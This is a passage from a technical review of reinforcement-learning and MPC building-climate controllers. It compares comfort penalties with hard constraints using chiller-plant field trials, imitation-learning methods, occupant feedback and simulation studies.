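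*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* applies projection to rooms with two controls, airflow and coil heat. The pairs of values that should keep a room within its band form a polygon, and the controller picks the point in it closest to the policy's choice. If the polygon is empty, the controller uses the policy's original action, so the limit has no effect when it is hardest to meet. In those cases, the MPC controller in the same study first makes the violation as small as it can and then reduces cost. Projection also becomes approximate or slow when the requirement concerns a distant or uncertain outcome, because the permitted actions no longer form a simple shape.

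Lagrangian training doesn't check individual actions. The designer sets a target d for violations, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty weight λ as the policy learns:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\big(\lambda_{\max},\ \max(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_c-d))\big)$$

Here Ĵ_c is the estimated violation under the current policy and η is a step size. The weight rises while violations exceed the target and falls once they drop below it, so the designer sets a tolerable amount of discomfort and the algorithm adjusts the weight to reach it. The target is met only on average, so a target of half a kelvin-hour a day permits a month with 29 days without violations and one day with 15 kelvin-hours of violation.

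The target also has to be reachable. Liebeskind and colleagues set it to zero, although their simulated house could start a run outside its comfort band. The estimated violation therefore never fell below the target, and the weight could only rise. In all ten training runs the weight ended at 100, the cap the researchers had chosen, so the constraint became a large fixed weight.

Fallback limits how long a failure lasts but doesn't prevent one. The monitoring system has to detect the breach, and the old controller has to handle whatever state the plant is in when it takes over. Fallback is most useful when combined with one of the other methods, as Luo and colleagues did.

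### The chiller-plant trials

In 2016, DeepMind and Google developed a system that recommended data centre cooling settings for people to apply. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes how they later gave it direct control. Luo and colleagues then adapted the core algorithm to the two chiller plants, which had more machines to manage. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

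Energy use was the only reward, so the 83 constraints had to cover everything else. The controller had to satisfy the 59 limits on its commands every time. Luo and colleagues considered it impossible to guarantee anything about future sensor readings, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant, so they aimed only for a controller that would respect the 24 limits on readings if its predictions were correct.

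The predictions came from an ensemble of ten neural networks. They had the same structure, but each started from different random weights and was trained on the data in a different order. Each network predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. For every constrained reading, it also predicted the highest value in that period if the limit was a ceiling, or the lowest if it was a floor. The team retrained the networks daily on all the data they had chosen to use up to that point.

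Every five minutes, control went through these steps:

1. Hand-written rules chose how many chillers to run.
2. The controller generated up to about 100,000 combinations of the other settings. It built them one setting at a time and dropped any partial combination that already broke an action constraint. It tried small changes from the current settings more often than large ones.
3. The ten networks predicted energy use and the 24 constrained readings for each combination.
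4. The controller discarded every combination that it judged too likely to break a limit on a reading.
5. On 95% of steps, it chose the combination with the best cautious estimate of energy use. On the other 5%, it explored by drawing one at random, with better odds for combinations that had low predicted energy use and more disagreement among the networks.
6. The building management system ran its own safety checks and could change the settings before passing them to the equipment.

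The disagreement among the networks made steps 4 and 5 cautious. For a reading with a ceiling u, a combination passed only if

$$\mu_c+\sigma_c\le u$$

where μ_c is the average of the ten predictions and σ_c is their standard deviation. Suppose the ceiling for the supply water is 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.6 °F. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the total is 44.9 and the combination passes. If it is 0.6, the total is 45.2 and the controller discards it. The controller then chose the lowest value of μ_E + σ_E, the same sum for energy, so it avoided settings that looked efficient but that the networks knew little about.

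This caution has a limit, since ten networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. Luo and colleagues had this problem when they used the old controller's records. That controller followed fixed rules and often made the same choices, so the networks learned to ignore the settings and predict from the plant's state alone. A filter that relied on these predictions couldn't have distinguished safe actions from dangerous ones.

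To fix this, the team gave each prediction only the inputs that mattered to it and tested the networks against relationships that engineers already knew, such as that two chillers use more energy than one when demand is low. They also trained only on data from the learned controller, although about ten times as much was available from the old one. These repairs were as important to safety as the list of limits, because 24 of the limits depended on the predictions.

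To measure savings, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's rule-based one for three months at each site. They excluded the two hours after each handover so that one controller's choices wouldn't affect the other's results. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling demand, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group. This is a strong design for a field trial because a hot week or a busy campus affects both controllers about equally.

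The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controller while preparing for the trials, so Luo and colleagues expect a larger saving at an average plant. But the trials took place between the hot and cold seasons, and the savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the machines ran close to capacity and the controller had fewer options. Savings over a full year could therefore be lower, especially in a hot climate.

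Luo and colleagues show violation rates for one site, where the learned controller met the limits on sensor readings most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. They conclude that the occupants were as comfortable as before. This evidence is indirect because it depends on the building managers' limits being a good proxy for comfort, and the limits that the paper gives as examples apply to the plant's water and machinery rather than to conditions in the occupied rooms.

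### Errors in the constraints

Luo and colleagues wrote the list of constraints with Trane and the facility managers before the trials began. Some of the rules were complicated. One limited a temperature t₁ as follows:

$$t_1\le\min\!\Big(h_3,\;3+\max\!\big(h_1,\min\big(l_1,\;l_1+\tfrac{h_1-l_1}{h_2-l_2}(o_1-l_2)\big)\big)\Big)$$

If h₁ is below l₁, the inner part is a limit that slides from l₁ down to h₁ as o₁ rises from l₂ to h₂. The rule then adds 3 degrees of tolerance and caps the result at h₃. Some of these symbols are sensor readings and others are values that a manager can change, so a rule that worked in spring might conflict with another rule by summer.

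Conflicting rules left the controller with no permitted action on some steps. Suppose one rule requires a water flow of at least 3,000 gallons a minute when two chillers run, and a manager has separately capped the flow at 2,800. Each rule is reasonable alone, but together they prohibit every action that runs two chillers. To repair a conflict, the team worked backwards through the filtering to find the rules responsible, then asked the managers which ones the plant needed.

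Limits that were too tight were harder to find, because the controller still had actions it could take. The team found them by regularly comparing the controller's decisions with those of the existing rule-based controller. In some periods, both controllers broke the written limits. A limit that the rule-based controller breaks during normal operation is probably a poor description of what the managers want, so the team relaxed those limits too.

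The rule against switching chillers more than once every two hours needed a different fix. Turning a chiller off safely required predicting whether the remaining ones could meet demand for the next two hours, but the controller's networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The limit was right but the method of enforcing it was inadequate, so the team moved the decision from the networks to the hand-written rules in step 1. They also excluded the order in which the chillers took turns from the learned controller's decisions, because balancing their running hours would have required predictions weeks ahead.

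### Whether constraints only move the problem

A defender of weighted rewards could say that this effort only moved the specification problem from weights to limits. Somebody still had to choose 45 °F over 44 or 46, and 83 constraints offer more chances for error than one weight does. A limit also treats a reading just inside it as perfectly acceptable and a reading just outside it as unacceptable, even though the two are nearly the same.

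A controller that minimises energy also makes errors in a limit matter more, because it runs up to the limit whenever that saves power. A limit meant for emergencies can then become the normal setting. An operator might keep the supply water at 43 °F for years under a written ceiling of 45 °F without anyone finding out whether 45 °F was acceptable. In the trials, the learned controller sometimes raised the water temperature all the way to its 45 °F ceiling, even compensating for a miscalibrated chiller sensor to get there.

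The trials also support an answer to this objection. The managers couldn't state penalty values, but they could judge particular situations, and the team used those judgments to correct the limits one at a time. Relaxing one limit didn't change what the others required. With a weighted reward, raising the penalty on one requirement makes the controller more likely to sacrifice all the others. Contradictory or overly tight limits also showed up in the logs, whereas a weight that is somewhat too low leaves the building slightly too cold but otherwise apparently normal.

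This answer doesn't work for requirements that nobody wrote down. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for controllers that have to work in unfamiliar simulated buildings. The reward is a weighted sum of comfort, energy cost and carbon, but the simulator also enforces minimum ventilation requirements. Dampers stay at least 10% open, no more than 70% of the air can recirculate, and a running air handler has to maintain a minimum pressure. Goldfeder and colleagues write that these requirements stop a controller from saving energy by shutting off all the air.

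However, a controller in the contest can also switch an air handler off, and the pressure floor applies only while the unit runs. The reward's comfort term depends on temperature, not air quality. On a mild day, a controller could therefore turn off the fans in a full building, keep every room within its temperature band and lose no reward. The rules allow this even though the organisers wrote them specifically to prevent it.

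The case for constraints is strongest when the requirement limits a command the controller sends and somebody has thought to specify it. A ventilation minimum that the controller can't override is clearly better than a penalty for stale air. The case is weaker for room temperature, because the guarantee depends on a model and the controller needs another rule for days when no action will keep the room warm enough.

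### Safe control since the trials

Later research has made some of these guarantees more precise, though mostly in simulation. Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility*, simulated room heating using data from a research apartment in Switzerland. The grid operator can ask the building to keep its energy use below a budget for a few hours. A filter divides the remaining budget by the remaining time to find the average rate of use that still meets the request. If the budget is 6 kWh for three hours and the heating uses 4 kWh in the first, it can average 1 kWh an hour after that. The filter lets the heating depart from this average by a tolerance, which it adjusts based on the room temperature and the electricity price.

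This filter met every request from the grid operator without a thermal model, because energy use follows directly from the heating command. It also cut energy use and cost by up to 50% compared with a rule-based controller. But Jüni and colleagues left comfort as a weighted penalty in the reward, and comfort violations rose slightly compared with the same learned controller without the filter. A controller will violate a soft requirement whenever it conflicts with a hard one, so choosing which requirements to make hard is part of the specification.

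*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) compares a learned controller with a rule-based one for the chillers at an Australian university. The learned controller was more efficient and followed the cooling demand more closely. It also broke the lower limit on part-load ratio, the share of a chiller's capacity in use, more often than the rule-based controller did, though only briefly and when demand was very low. The paper still describes the learned controller as better overall at keeping within constraints. That may be fair if short breaches at low load do no harm, but then the limit should probably have included an exception for them.

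Another approach is to check a policy after training instead of supervising it while it runs. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* tries to prove that a policy will always keep eight simulated zones between 20 and 26 °C. It simulates a year and estimates how much the next temperature could change if the building's starting state, or conditions such as the weather, were slightly different. This estimate, called the safety buffer, is 0.997 °C. If every simulated temperature stays at least that far inside the limits, nearby states should stay within them too.

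The reported evidence doesn't quite establish this. The proof requires the simulated temperatures to stay between about 21 and 25 °C, but the paper shows only that they stayed between 20 and 26 °C. The buffer also depends on the largest sensitivities in the simulated data, and the true ones could be larger.

The researchers retrained the policy for the certificate with a weight of 0.99 on comfort, because a policy that gives more weight to energy runs closer to the edge of the band and is harder to certify. The policy behind the paper's headline results, which was not the certified one, had at least one zone outside the band 15.4% of the time. The guarantee therefore still depended on someone choosing a suitable weight.

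Shi and Jones accept that some violations will happen and let the user set a budget for them in kelvin-hours. After each step, the controller compares the actual violation with the allowance for that step. Unused allowance accumulates and lets the controller widen the comfort band up to a fixed maximum, but the controller loses that freedom when violations exceed the allowance. In three six-day tests in an occupied home, average violations stayed close to or below the budget. The controller used MPC rather than RL, but a budget in kelvin-hours could also serve as the target in Lagrangian training.

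A resident can understand such a budget much more easily than a penalty weight. But it limits a running average, so mild days can offset violations on a cold one. At 0.02 kelvin-hours per 15-minute step, five days without a violation would leave 9.6 kelvin-hours unused, enough to keep a room 1 K below its band for more than nine hours. The maximum widening limits how far the controller will deliberately let the temperature drift, but not how long the drift can last while some of the budget remains.

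Trane continued with a different partner, the building-control company BrainBox AI, which it acquired in January 2025 after more than two years of collaboration, according to ESG Post's *AI pilot cuts energy use 15% at AWS sites*. The 15% saving came from a pilot at Amazon fulfilment sites. It isn't directly comparable with the 9% and 13% from the chiller plants, because warehouses have different comfort needs and savings depend heavily on how good the old controls were.

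More field evidence may come from the Smart Buildings Challenge, whose organisers include Google researchers. The organisers plan live trials at four sites after the contest's final deadline in January 2027. Contestants won't control the physical equipment directly.

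## The case for learning the objective from past operation and from occupants

Setting weights or limits requires somebody to state in advance what a building should do, and owners often can't. The managers of the chiller plants struggled to list their constraints, and even a clear request can turn out to be wrong. The occupants of the Indiana house asked for 18 °C overnight, but Mulayim and colleagues report that two of the occupants' three discomfort complaints came when the house was at that temperature.

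Some researchers therefore want the controller to learn what people prefer. *TUNEOPT*, for example, proposes an RL agent that learns the trade-off between energy and comfort, which experts usually tune by hand. Such an agent could learn from a building's logs, which record what the old controller did in thousands of situations, and from occupants, who show that they dislike the temperature when they turn up the thermostat.

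### Copying the old controller

Imitation learning trains a controller to reproduce recorded decisions. In the simplest version, a neural network learns to output the action the old controller took in the same situation. Chen, Cai and Bergés replaced the neural network with a small MPC controller in *Gnu-RL* (2019) and extended the work in a longer article of the same name (2020). They argue that an expert can demonstrate good behaviour more easily than write it down.

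The controller predicts the next room temperature with a linear model:

$$x_{t+1}=A\,x_t+B_u\,u_t+B_d\,d_t$$

Here x is the room temperature, u is the action, such as the airflow, and d stands for outside influences such as weather and occupancy. The controller looks a few hours ahead and chooses the actions that minimise

$$\sum_t\Big[\tfrac{\eta}{2}\,(x_t-x_t^{\text{set}})^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\,|u_t|\Big]$$

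where η is the weight on comfort. This MPC policy is differentiable, which means that the training algorithm can calculate how the planned action would change if any number in the model changed slightly. If the old controller supplied more cool air than the policy would have, the algorithm can adjust A, B_u and B_d to bring the two closer.

The algorithm minimises a loss with two parts:

$$L=\sum_t\Big[\lambda\,(x_{t+1}-\hat x_{t+1})^2+(u_t-\hat u_t)^2\Big]$$

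The first part of the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next temperature, and the second measures how far the policy's action is from the recorded one. Engineers who distrust the old controller can raise λ to give temperature errors more weight relative to action errors.

Chen and colleagues found that a model can predict accurately and still produce a poor controller. In a simulated office, a model fitted only to predict temperatures had a typical error of 0.15 °C, but the resulting controller consistently supplied too little heat. Buildings in normal use stay near the same temperature, so a model can predict well without learning how strongly the heating affects the room. Copying the old controller's actions helps because they show how much heat it needed to supply.

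Once the Gnu-RL controller takes over the building, it keeps adjusting the same model, but now to increase its reward. In the same simulated office, Chen and colleagues compared this with updates that only reduced prediction error. Both versions started from the same imitation training. Over three winter months, the version trained on prediction error used 28% less heat, but its average PPD was 18.8%, compared with 9.6% for the version trained on reward.

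Mulayim and colleagues planned to use Gnu-RL in the Indiana house but found it unworkable there, so they used a modified version called Ibex-RL. It replaces the general linear model with a physical one:

$$C\frac{dT}{dt}=\frac{T_m-T}{R_m}+\frac{T_{\text{out}}-T}{R_{\text{out}}}+\text{COP}\cdot P_{hp}+\eta_b P_{bh}+A_{\text{eff}}I_{\text{sol}}$$

The left side is the heat that warms the indoor air. The right side includes the heat flowing between the air and the building's heavy materials, at temperature T_m, and between the air and the outdoors. The resistances R_m and R_out set how easily this heat flows. The remaining terms are heat from the heat pump, the electric backup heater and the sun. COP is the heat pump's heat output per unit of electricity, and η_b is the backup heater's efficiency.

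Ibex-RL also learns three cost weights, for temperature error, heat-pump power and backup power. During imitation, it fits these weights and the physical model together. Each midnight after deployment, it first adjusts the physical model to reduce the past day's prediction errors, then adjusts the weights to increase the expected reward of its plan for the next 24 hours.

Neither method gets its final objective from the records. Chen and colleagues left the comfort weight to engineers, so their controller could learn only about the building from imitation. If the old controller cooled less than that weight would justify, fitting its actions could distort the building model. Ibex-RL's nightly updates optimize for a reward that Mulayim and colleagues wrote by hand, with a discomfort weight they chose by running simulations. Users of INFERLab's *Ibex-RL*, the method's public code, have to edit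 the reward function to change the reward.

### Three weeks in a conference room

Chen and colleagues tested Gnu-RL in a 20 m² campus conference room from 5 to 25 June 2019. Every 15 minutes, the controller chose how much cool air to supply. It kept the old controller's airflow limits, including a higher minimum when people were present, and updated its model at midnight each day.

The old controller didn't hold its setpoint well, so the researchers trained on 20 hand-picked days from summer 2017 when it had done reasonably well. They picked another 13 days from 2018 to test the fit. This selection was sensible, but it meant that the researchers had decided what good control looked like before the imitation began.

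The controller performed worse in its first days than the test had suggested. It cooled the room before meetings, as intended, but tended to overshoot. In the second week it supplied too little cooling, but by the end it was following the setpoint fairly well. Over the whole trial, the typical temperature error in occupied hours was 1.0 °F (about 0.6 °C), compared with 2.4 °F in June 2017 and 2.7 °F in June 2018 under the old controller.

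Cooling demand was 82.8 kWh, 16.7% below the 99.4 kWh that Chen and colleagues estimated for the old controller. They based that estimate on the two earlier Junes, adjusted for outdoor temperature and the length of the trial. But cooling demand in those two Junes differed by more than the reported saving. The room needed 169.4 kWh in June 2017 and 130.7 kWh in June 2018, although 2018 was slightly warmer. Something other than the weather, perhaps how often people used the room, had a large effect on demand.

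Gnu-RL also had the room's booking calendar and an occupancy sensor, while the old controller followed a fixed schedule from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. A simple rule that used the calendar might have saved much of the same cooling. The improvement in temperature control is more convincing because it is so large, but the engineers already knew how to write an objective for following a setpoint.

### What steady records leave out

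A controller can learn little about a building from records in which the temperature barely changes. Mulayim and colleagues trained Ibex-RL on data from November 2023, when the house's setpoints were mostly constant.

If a house always stays at exactly 20 °C, the left side of the heat equation is zero, so the heat capacity C could have any value. The heat flow from the building's heavy materials is constant too. Materials at 26 °C with a resistance of 2 °C per kilowatt would supply 3 kW, and so would materials at 23 °C with a resistance of 1 °C per kilowatt. Both models fit the records perfectly. If the setpoint then drops to 18 °C, the first model predicts 4 kW from the materials and the second predicts 5 kW, so controllers using the two models would plan different amounts of heating.

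Ibex-RL's fitted model showed signs of this problem. It estimated the temperature of the heavy materials at 26.25 °C, about six degrees warmer than the rooms. The model has no term for heat from people and appliances, so this unrealistically high estimate may have compensated for the missing heat. The MPC controller's model, fitted to a different winter, estimated the materials' temperature at 20.6 °C. The occupants had programmed lower temperatures at night that winter, and the daily cooling and warming gave the researchers more information about how the house responded.

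Records of steady operation also leave the value of comfort unclear. With the quadratic penalty described earlier and a heating cost of 10 cents per degree-hour, a penalty coefficient of 50 would leave the room 0.1 K below its target, and a coefficient of 500 would leave it 0.01 K below. Few building sensors could measure the difference, so the records would fit either coefficient. An ordinary thermostat also holds its setpoint whatever electricity costs, so its log shows which temperature somebody chose but not how much they would have paid to keep it. Records from an owner who lowered the setpoint when prices rose would be much more useful.

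Engineers could learn more about the building by deliberately varying the setpoints, but the operating records would then reflect an experiment instead of the old controller's normal routine, and a new controller trained to imitate those records would copy the experiment too. Mulayim and colleagues chose to imitate the normal routine faithfully, knowing that their initial building model would be imperfect.

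### Good and bad habits

A controller can learn something useful by imitation that nobody thought to specify. A heat pump delivers several units of heat for each unit of electricity, while an electric backup heater delivers about one. Ibex-RL gave backup power a high cost weight after copying the old thermostat's behaviour, and the weight was still high at the end of the trial. Mulayim and colleagues warn that if they had fitted the weights only to the written reward, the controller might not have learned to avoid backup heat without a separate penalty.

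Imitation may not have been essential for this, however. On one cold day, the MPC controller, which didn't use imitation, turned the backup heater on once, as Ibex-RL did, while the ordinary thermostat turned it on three times. A model that includes each heater's efficiency already gives a controller a reason to prefer the heat pump. Imitation is more valuable when the old controller avoids something for a reason the model leaves out, such as noise at night.

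A controller that learns from past operation can also copy its faults. Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2025), in *Practical deployment of reinforcement learning for building controls*, recorded an on-off controller for 15 days in a small Swiss office with heating pipes in the ceiling. During working hours, that controller opened the valve fully when the room fell below 21 °C and closed it above 23 °C. A neural network learned to copy it, then ran the office for two weeks while continuing to learn from a hand-written reward.

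The new controller improved in some ways on the old one it learned from. Silvestri and colleagues compared them in a simulated copy of the office, replaying the new controller's actions and running the old controller under the same conditions. The new controller used 41% less energy, and its total temperature violations were 43% lower. They credit most of this to learning after deployment. But the controller collected 576 five-minute steps between updates, or about seven updates in two weeks, and it is unclear how much it could have learned in that time.

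The new controller also behaved much like an on-off switch, as the controller it learned from had, even though the valve could open to any position. As it explored, it added frequent small changes, which Silvestri and colleagues warn could wear out the valve. The reward had no penalty for moving the valve, so it did not directly discourage either behavior.

On one occasion, the controller left the heating off during working hours although the room was below 21 °C. Silvestri and colleagues think it predicted that the occupants' body heat would warm the room. The old controller's rules used only the temperature and the time, so an exact copy would have ignored the number of people present. The network may have learned a coincidental pattern from 15 days of records, or learned the error after deployment.

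### Overrides, votes and comparisons

Occupants can provide evidence that the old controller's records lack. A thermostat change shows that at least one person disliked the temperature and whether they wanted it warmer or cooler. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Thermal Comfort* converts simulated people's thermostat changes into rewards and finds that a controller can learn from those rewards alone.

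BrainBox AI's *Comfort speaks in more than one way* describes a study in an occupied academic building in Ottawa, where a multi-armed bandit learned from real thermostat overrides. A multi-armed bandit is a simple form of RL that tries several options and gradually favours those with the best results. This one counted a win when it lowered energy use without an override, and a loss when somebody changed the thermostat. It learned different temperatures for different zones. In a zone where people accepted slightly cooler winter temperatures, it saved up to 12.7% of energy, while people in another zone preferred warmer conditions. A single setpoint for the whole building would not have accounted for this difference.

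Comfort votes ask people directly. Lee, He and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation Studies on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Control with Human Interaction*, simulated a private office of 9 m² whose occupant felt cold, comfortable or hot at each ten-minute step. The feeling was random, with probabilities that depended on the air temperature, and comfort was most likely at about 22 °C. The reward subtracted 100 whenever the occupant felt cold or hot. If the chance of comfort at some temperature is p, the average penalty there is

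$$100\,(1-p)$$

so the controller can learn a gradual comfort curve even though each vote has only three possible values.

The controller could observe only the air temperature, the time and whether the room was occupied. Over 5,000 simulated days, it performed about as well as a simpler controller that aimed for 22 °C and knew the full state of the room and the weather. This is a good result for learning from votes, although the simulated occupant always answered and never changed their preferences.

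The designers still had to decide how much weight to give a vote. Running the equipment at 1,000 watts incurred a penalty of 10 in an occupied room, a tenth of the penalty for one uncomfortable step, but 1,000 in an empty room. The reward therefore strongly favored not cooling the office before the occupant arrived, however uncomfortable the first few minutes might be. Occupant votes couldn't correct this because the error was in the energy term.

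Preference comparisons can provide the missing exchange rate. An engineer shows somebody two possible days, A and B, and asks which they would choose. The usual model assumes that the chance of choosing A rises with the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

The algorithm then looks for the reward that best fits the answers. Suppose day A uses 60 kWh and has no discomfort, while day B uses 50 kWh and has 5 kelvin-hours of discomfort. If a manager chooses each about half the time, the two days have equal rewards, so avoiding a kelvin-hour of discomfort is worth 2 kWh to that manager. Like the chiller-plant managers, this one may find it easier to judge cases than to set a weight. But a manager comparing two charts doesn't feel the cold, and may accept discomfort that the occupants wouldn't.

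### Silence and disagreement

A system that learns from overrides usually treats the absence of an override as approval. But people may leave the thermostat alone because they are busy, don't know how to use it, or have found that changing it makes no difference. If three people are uncomfortable and each has a 10% chance of touching the thermostat, there is a 73% chance that nobody does. The Ottawa system's scoring would count that as a success if energy use also fell. An empty room produces no overrides either, so the system needs to know when people are present.

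When people deal with a cold room by putting on a coat instead of changing the thermostat, an override log doesn't record their discomfort. Qingyan Chen and colleagues at Purdue University modelled occupants who could change their clothing as well as the thermostat.

Missing complaints have the same effect as a low comfort weight. If people report one in ten uncomfortable hours, a penalty of 100 per complaint amounts to a penalty of 10 per uncomfortable hour. A designer who knew the reporting rate could raise the penalty to compensate, but if people report at different rates, the controller will still favour whoever complains most. Asking everyone at random times would reduce this bias, but it would also interrupt them.

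Overrides also mean different things in different buildings. A homeowner who turns up the heating usually pays for it, so the decision partly reflects the price. An office worker pays nothing, so their override shows that they want more warmth but not whether the warmth is worth its cost.

People who share a room may want different temperatures even if they all report honestly. Lee and colleagues write that a real version of their system would need a voting interface, but their simulation had only one occupant. Suppose two people in an office are comfortable at 21 °C and a third needs 23 °C. A majority vote would leave the third person cold every day. Setting the room to 22 °C might leave all three slightly uncomfortable, and alternating between 21 °C and 23 °C would leave each of them uncomfortable some of the time. The votes don't determine which option is fairest, so the owner still has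 to choose how to combine them.

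## Whether a weight or a constraint works better

Whether preferences come from a manager, a log or a vote, the designer has to express them as a weight in the objective or as a constraint. Two studies from November 2026 compare the two in simulation, each keeping the building and algorithm the same. Their results depend largely on the shadow price of comfort, which is how much a building saves when its controller relaxes a comfort requirement by one unit.

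### What a kelvin-hour costs

As an illustration, suppose that letting a room fall 2 K below its comfort band saves 0.3 kWh every hour. Each hour adds 2 kelvin-hours of violation, so the shadow price is

$$\frac{0.3\ \text{kWh}}{2\ \text{K h}} = 0.15\ \text{kWh per kelvin-hour}$$

Now let the objective charge w kWh for each kelvin-hour. If the saving is proportional to the depth, a room x kelvin below the band saves 0.15x kWh an hour and incurs a penalty of wx. The net cost of the violation is

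$$(w-0.15)\,x$$

With a weight w of 0.10 kWh per kelvin-hour, leaving the room 2 K too cold raises the controller's reward by 0.1 kWh an hour, while a weight of 0.20 lowers it by the same amount. Breaking the limit therefore increases the reward whenever w is below 0.15.

The weight represents how much someone values comfort, while the shadow price depends on the building, its equipment and the weather. In this example, a manager who values a kelvin-hour at 2 kWh would get a warm room. In a draughty building where a kelvin-hour takes 3 kWh, the same weight would leave the room cold, and the controller would be correctly following the manager's stated preference.

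### Why a large enough weight acts as a constraint

Let E(b) be the least energy a controller can use if it may run up b kelvin-hours of violation. A hard constraint sets b to zero, so the controller uses E(0). A weighted controller chooses b to minimise E(b) + wb. Suppose the first kelvin-hour saves energy at a rate μ and later ones save no more than that. Then

$$E(b)\ \ge\ E(0)-\mu b \quad\Rightarrow\quad E(b)+wb\ \ge\ E(0)+(w-\mu)\,b$$

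If w is greater than μ, any violation makes the total higher than E(0), so the weighted controller chooses the same plan as the constrained one. Raising the weight further doesn't change the plan, so in the example above, weights of 0.2 and 200 would both keep the room in its band.

Engineers call this an exact penalty. In *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates*, Jerez, Goulart and colleagues (2013) state that when a problem has many limits, a linear weight has to exceed the largest of the limits' shadow prices. They add that designers usually don't know this threshold in advance, because it has to cover every state the system might start from. Designers therefore find a weight by tuning. Both November studies cite an earlier treatment for MPC, Kerrigan and Maciejowski's *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (2000).

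The penalty has to be linear, because a quadratic one always leaves a small violation, as in the earlier example of a room kept 1 K below its band. *Efficient Computation of Feedback Control for Constrained Systems* (2018) shows that solutions with a quadratic penalty approach the constrained solution only as the penalty grows without limit. Shi and Jones ran MPC with a quadratic penalty in an occupied Swiss house, for two days at each of three weights. The average violation was 0.0057 kelvin-hours per 15-minute step at a weight of 50 and about nine times higher, 0.0537, at a weight of 1, though changes in the weather between runs may explain part of the difference. A resident could hardly have predicted either figure from the weight.

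The proof also assumes that the first kelvin-hour of violation saves the most energy, which may not hold for on-off equipment. Suppose a pump draws 500 W whenever it runs, and skipping one 15-minute run would leave a room 0.05 K too cold for those 15 minutes. Skipping the run saves 0.125 kWh for 0.0125 kelvin-hours of violation, or 10 kWh per kelvin-hour. A weight well above the building's typical shadow price could still be too small to stop the controller from skipping it.

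A weight and a constraint can lead to the same plan only if some plan keeps the room within its band. If none does, the plan chosen under a linear penalty approaches the one with the least possible violation as the weight grows.

### Twelve weights in one heat-pump house

Liebeskind and colleagues compared the treatments in a BOPTEST model of a 192 m² house in Brussels with a heat pump and floor heating. They ran MPC and two learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG, at each of their twelve weights. Both algorithms train one network to choose actions and others to estimate future reward, but SAC also rewards some randomness in its actions.

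In the hard version, MPC had a weight of 1,000, and each learning algorithm was trained in a Lagrangian version with the penalty weight capped at 100. By the paper's definitions, a weight of 1 makes one kelvin-hour count as much as 4 kWh of electricity for the whole house. The twelve weights therefore ranged from 0.08 to 8 kWh per kelvin-hour, while the Lagrangian cap was 400 and the hard MPC weight was 4,000 in the same units.

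The results are averages over three two-week periods outside the summer:

| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (K h) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional baseline | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG, weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| MPC, hard | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG, Lagrangian | 2.76 | 12.7 |
| SAC, weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
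| DDPG, weight 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |

Replacing a weight of 2 with a hard constraint raised energy use by 7% with MPC, 30% with DDPG and 33% with SAC. At a weight of 2, the three algorithms' energy use differed by at most 2%. Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the formulation and the weight affect energy use more than the choice of algorithm does.

That conclusion holds at a weight of 2 but not throughout the table. Among the hard controllers, the learned ones used 20 to 22% more energy than MPC. Even at a weight of 2, the learned controllers matched MPC on energy but had about twice as many violations.

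Better comfort doesn't fully explain the 33% increase either. The Lagrangian SAC controller used 30% more energy than MPC with a weight of 2 and had slightly more violations. With DDPG, the Lagrangian version reduced average violations from 14.3 to 12.7 kelvin-hours, but each figure varied by about 6 kelvin-hours between training runs, so comfort may not have improved.

A better explanation is that very large penalties lead a learned controller with limited information to use extra heat. MPC estimated how much heat the walls and floor held and received exact forecasts of the weather and of heat from people and appliances. The learned controllers had no estimate of the stored heat and no forecasts of heat from people and appliances. If the penalty for a small mistake equals the penalty for using hundreds of kilowatt-hours, a controller that can't predict the temperature precisely does best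 by heating more than it expects to need.

In this house, raising the weight from 2 to 1,000 added 7% to energy use with MPC, while raising it from 2 to only 100 added 33% with DDPG and 47% with SAC. The difference matters because a common defence of weighted rewards is that a designer who is unsure of the shadow price can just choose a very large weight.

### The cost of the last violations

The energy needed to avoid a kelvin-hour rose about a hundredfold as the controllers approached the hard version. For weights between 0.05 and 0.4, Liebeskind and colleagues' figures work out at roughly 0.1 to 0.6 kWh per kelvin-hour for the whole house. For weights between 0.375 and 2, the figure was up to 6.5 kWh. The final move to the hard version used 13 kWh per kelvin-hour avoided with MPC, 25 with SAC and 75 with DDPG. The MPC figure is the best estimate of the energy the building itself requires,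 because the learned controllers' figures include energy they wasted.

Shi and Jones's results support the low end of this range. They simulated the same house during its coldest period, with somewhat different comfort bands and a controller that followed a violation budget. Loosening the budget from 0.02 to 0.05 kelvin-hours per step allowed about 40 more kelvin-hours of violation over two weeks and saved about 15 kWh, or about 0.4 kWh per extra kelvin-hour.

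Removing the first violations takes little energy because almost any heating helps, but removing later ones requires more careful timing. The conventional baseline had no forecast of when the comfort band would tighten, and half its violations came in the two hours after a change in the band. A controller can prevent these by heating the floor beforehand, but the house loses some of that heat before anyone needs it.

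Over two weeks, the MPC controller with a hard constraint used 28 kWh more than the one with a weight of 2 and avoided 2.1 kelvin-hours of temperature violations, equivalent to being one degree too cold for about two hours. A household might reasonably prefer to save the energy. A hard constraint can't represent that preference, because it requires the controller to remove every violation it can, however much energy that takes.

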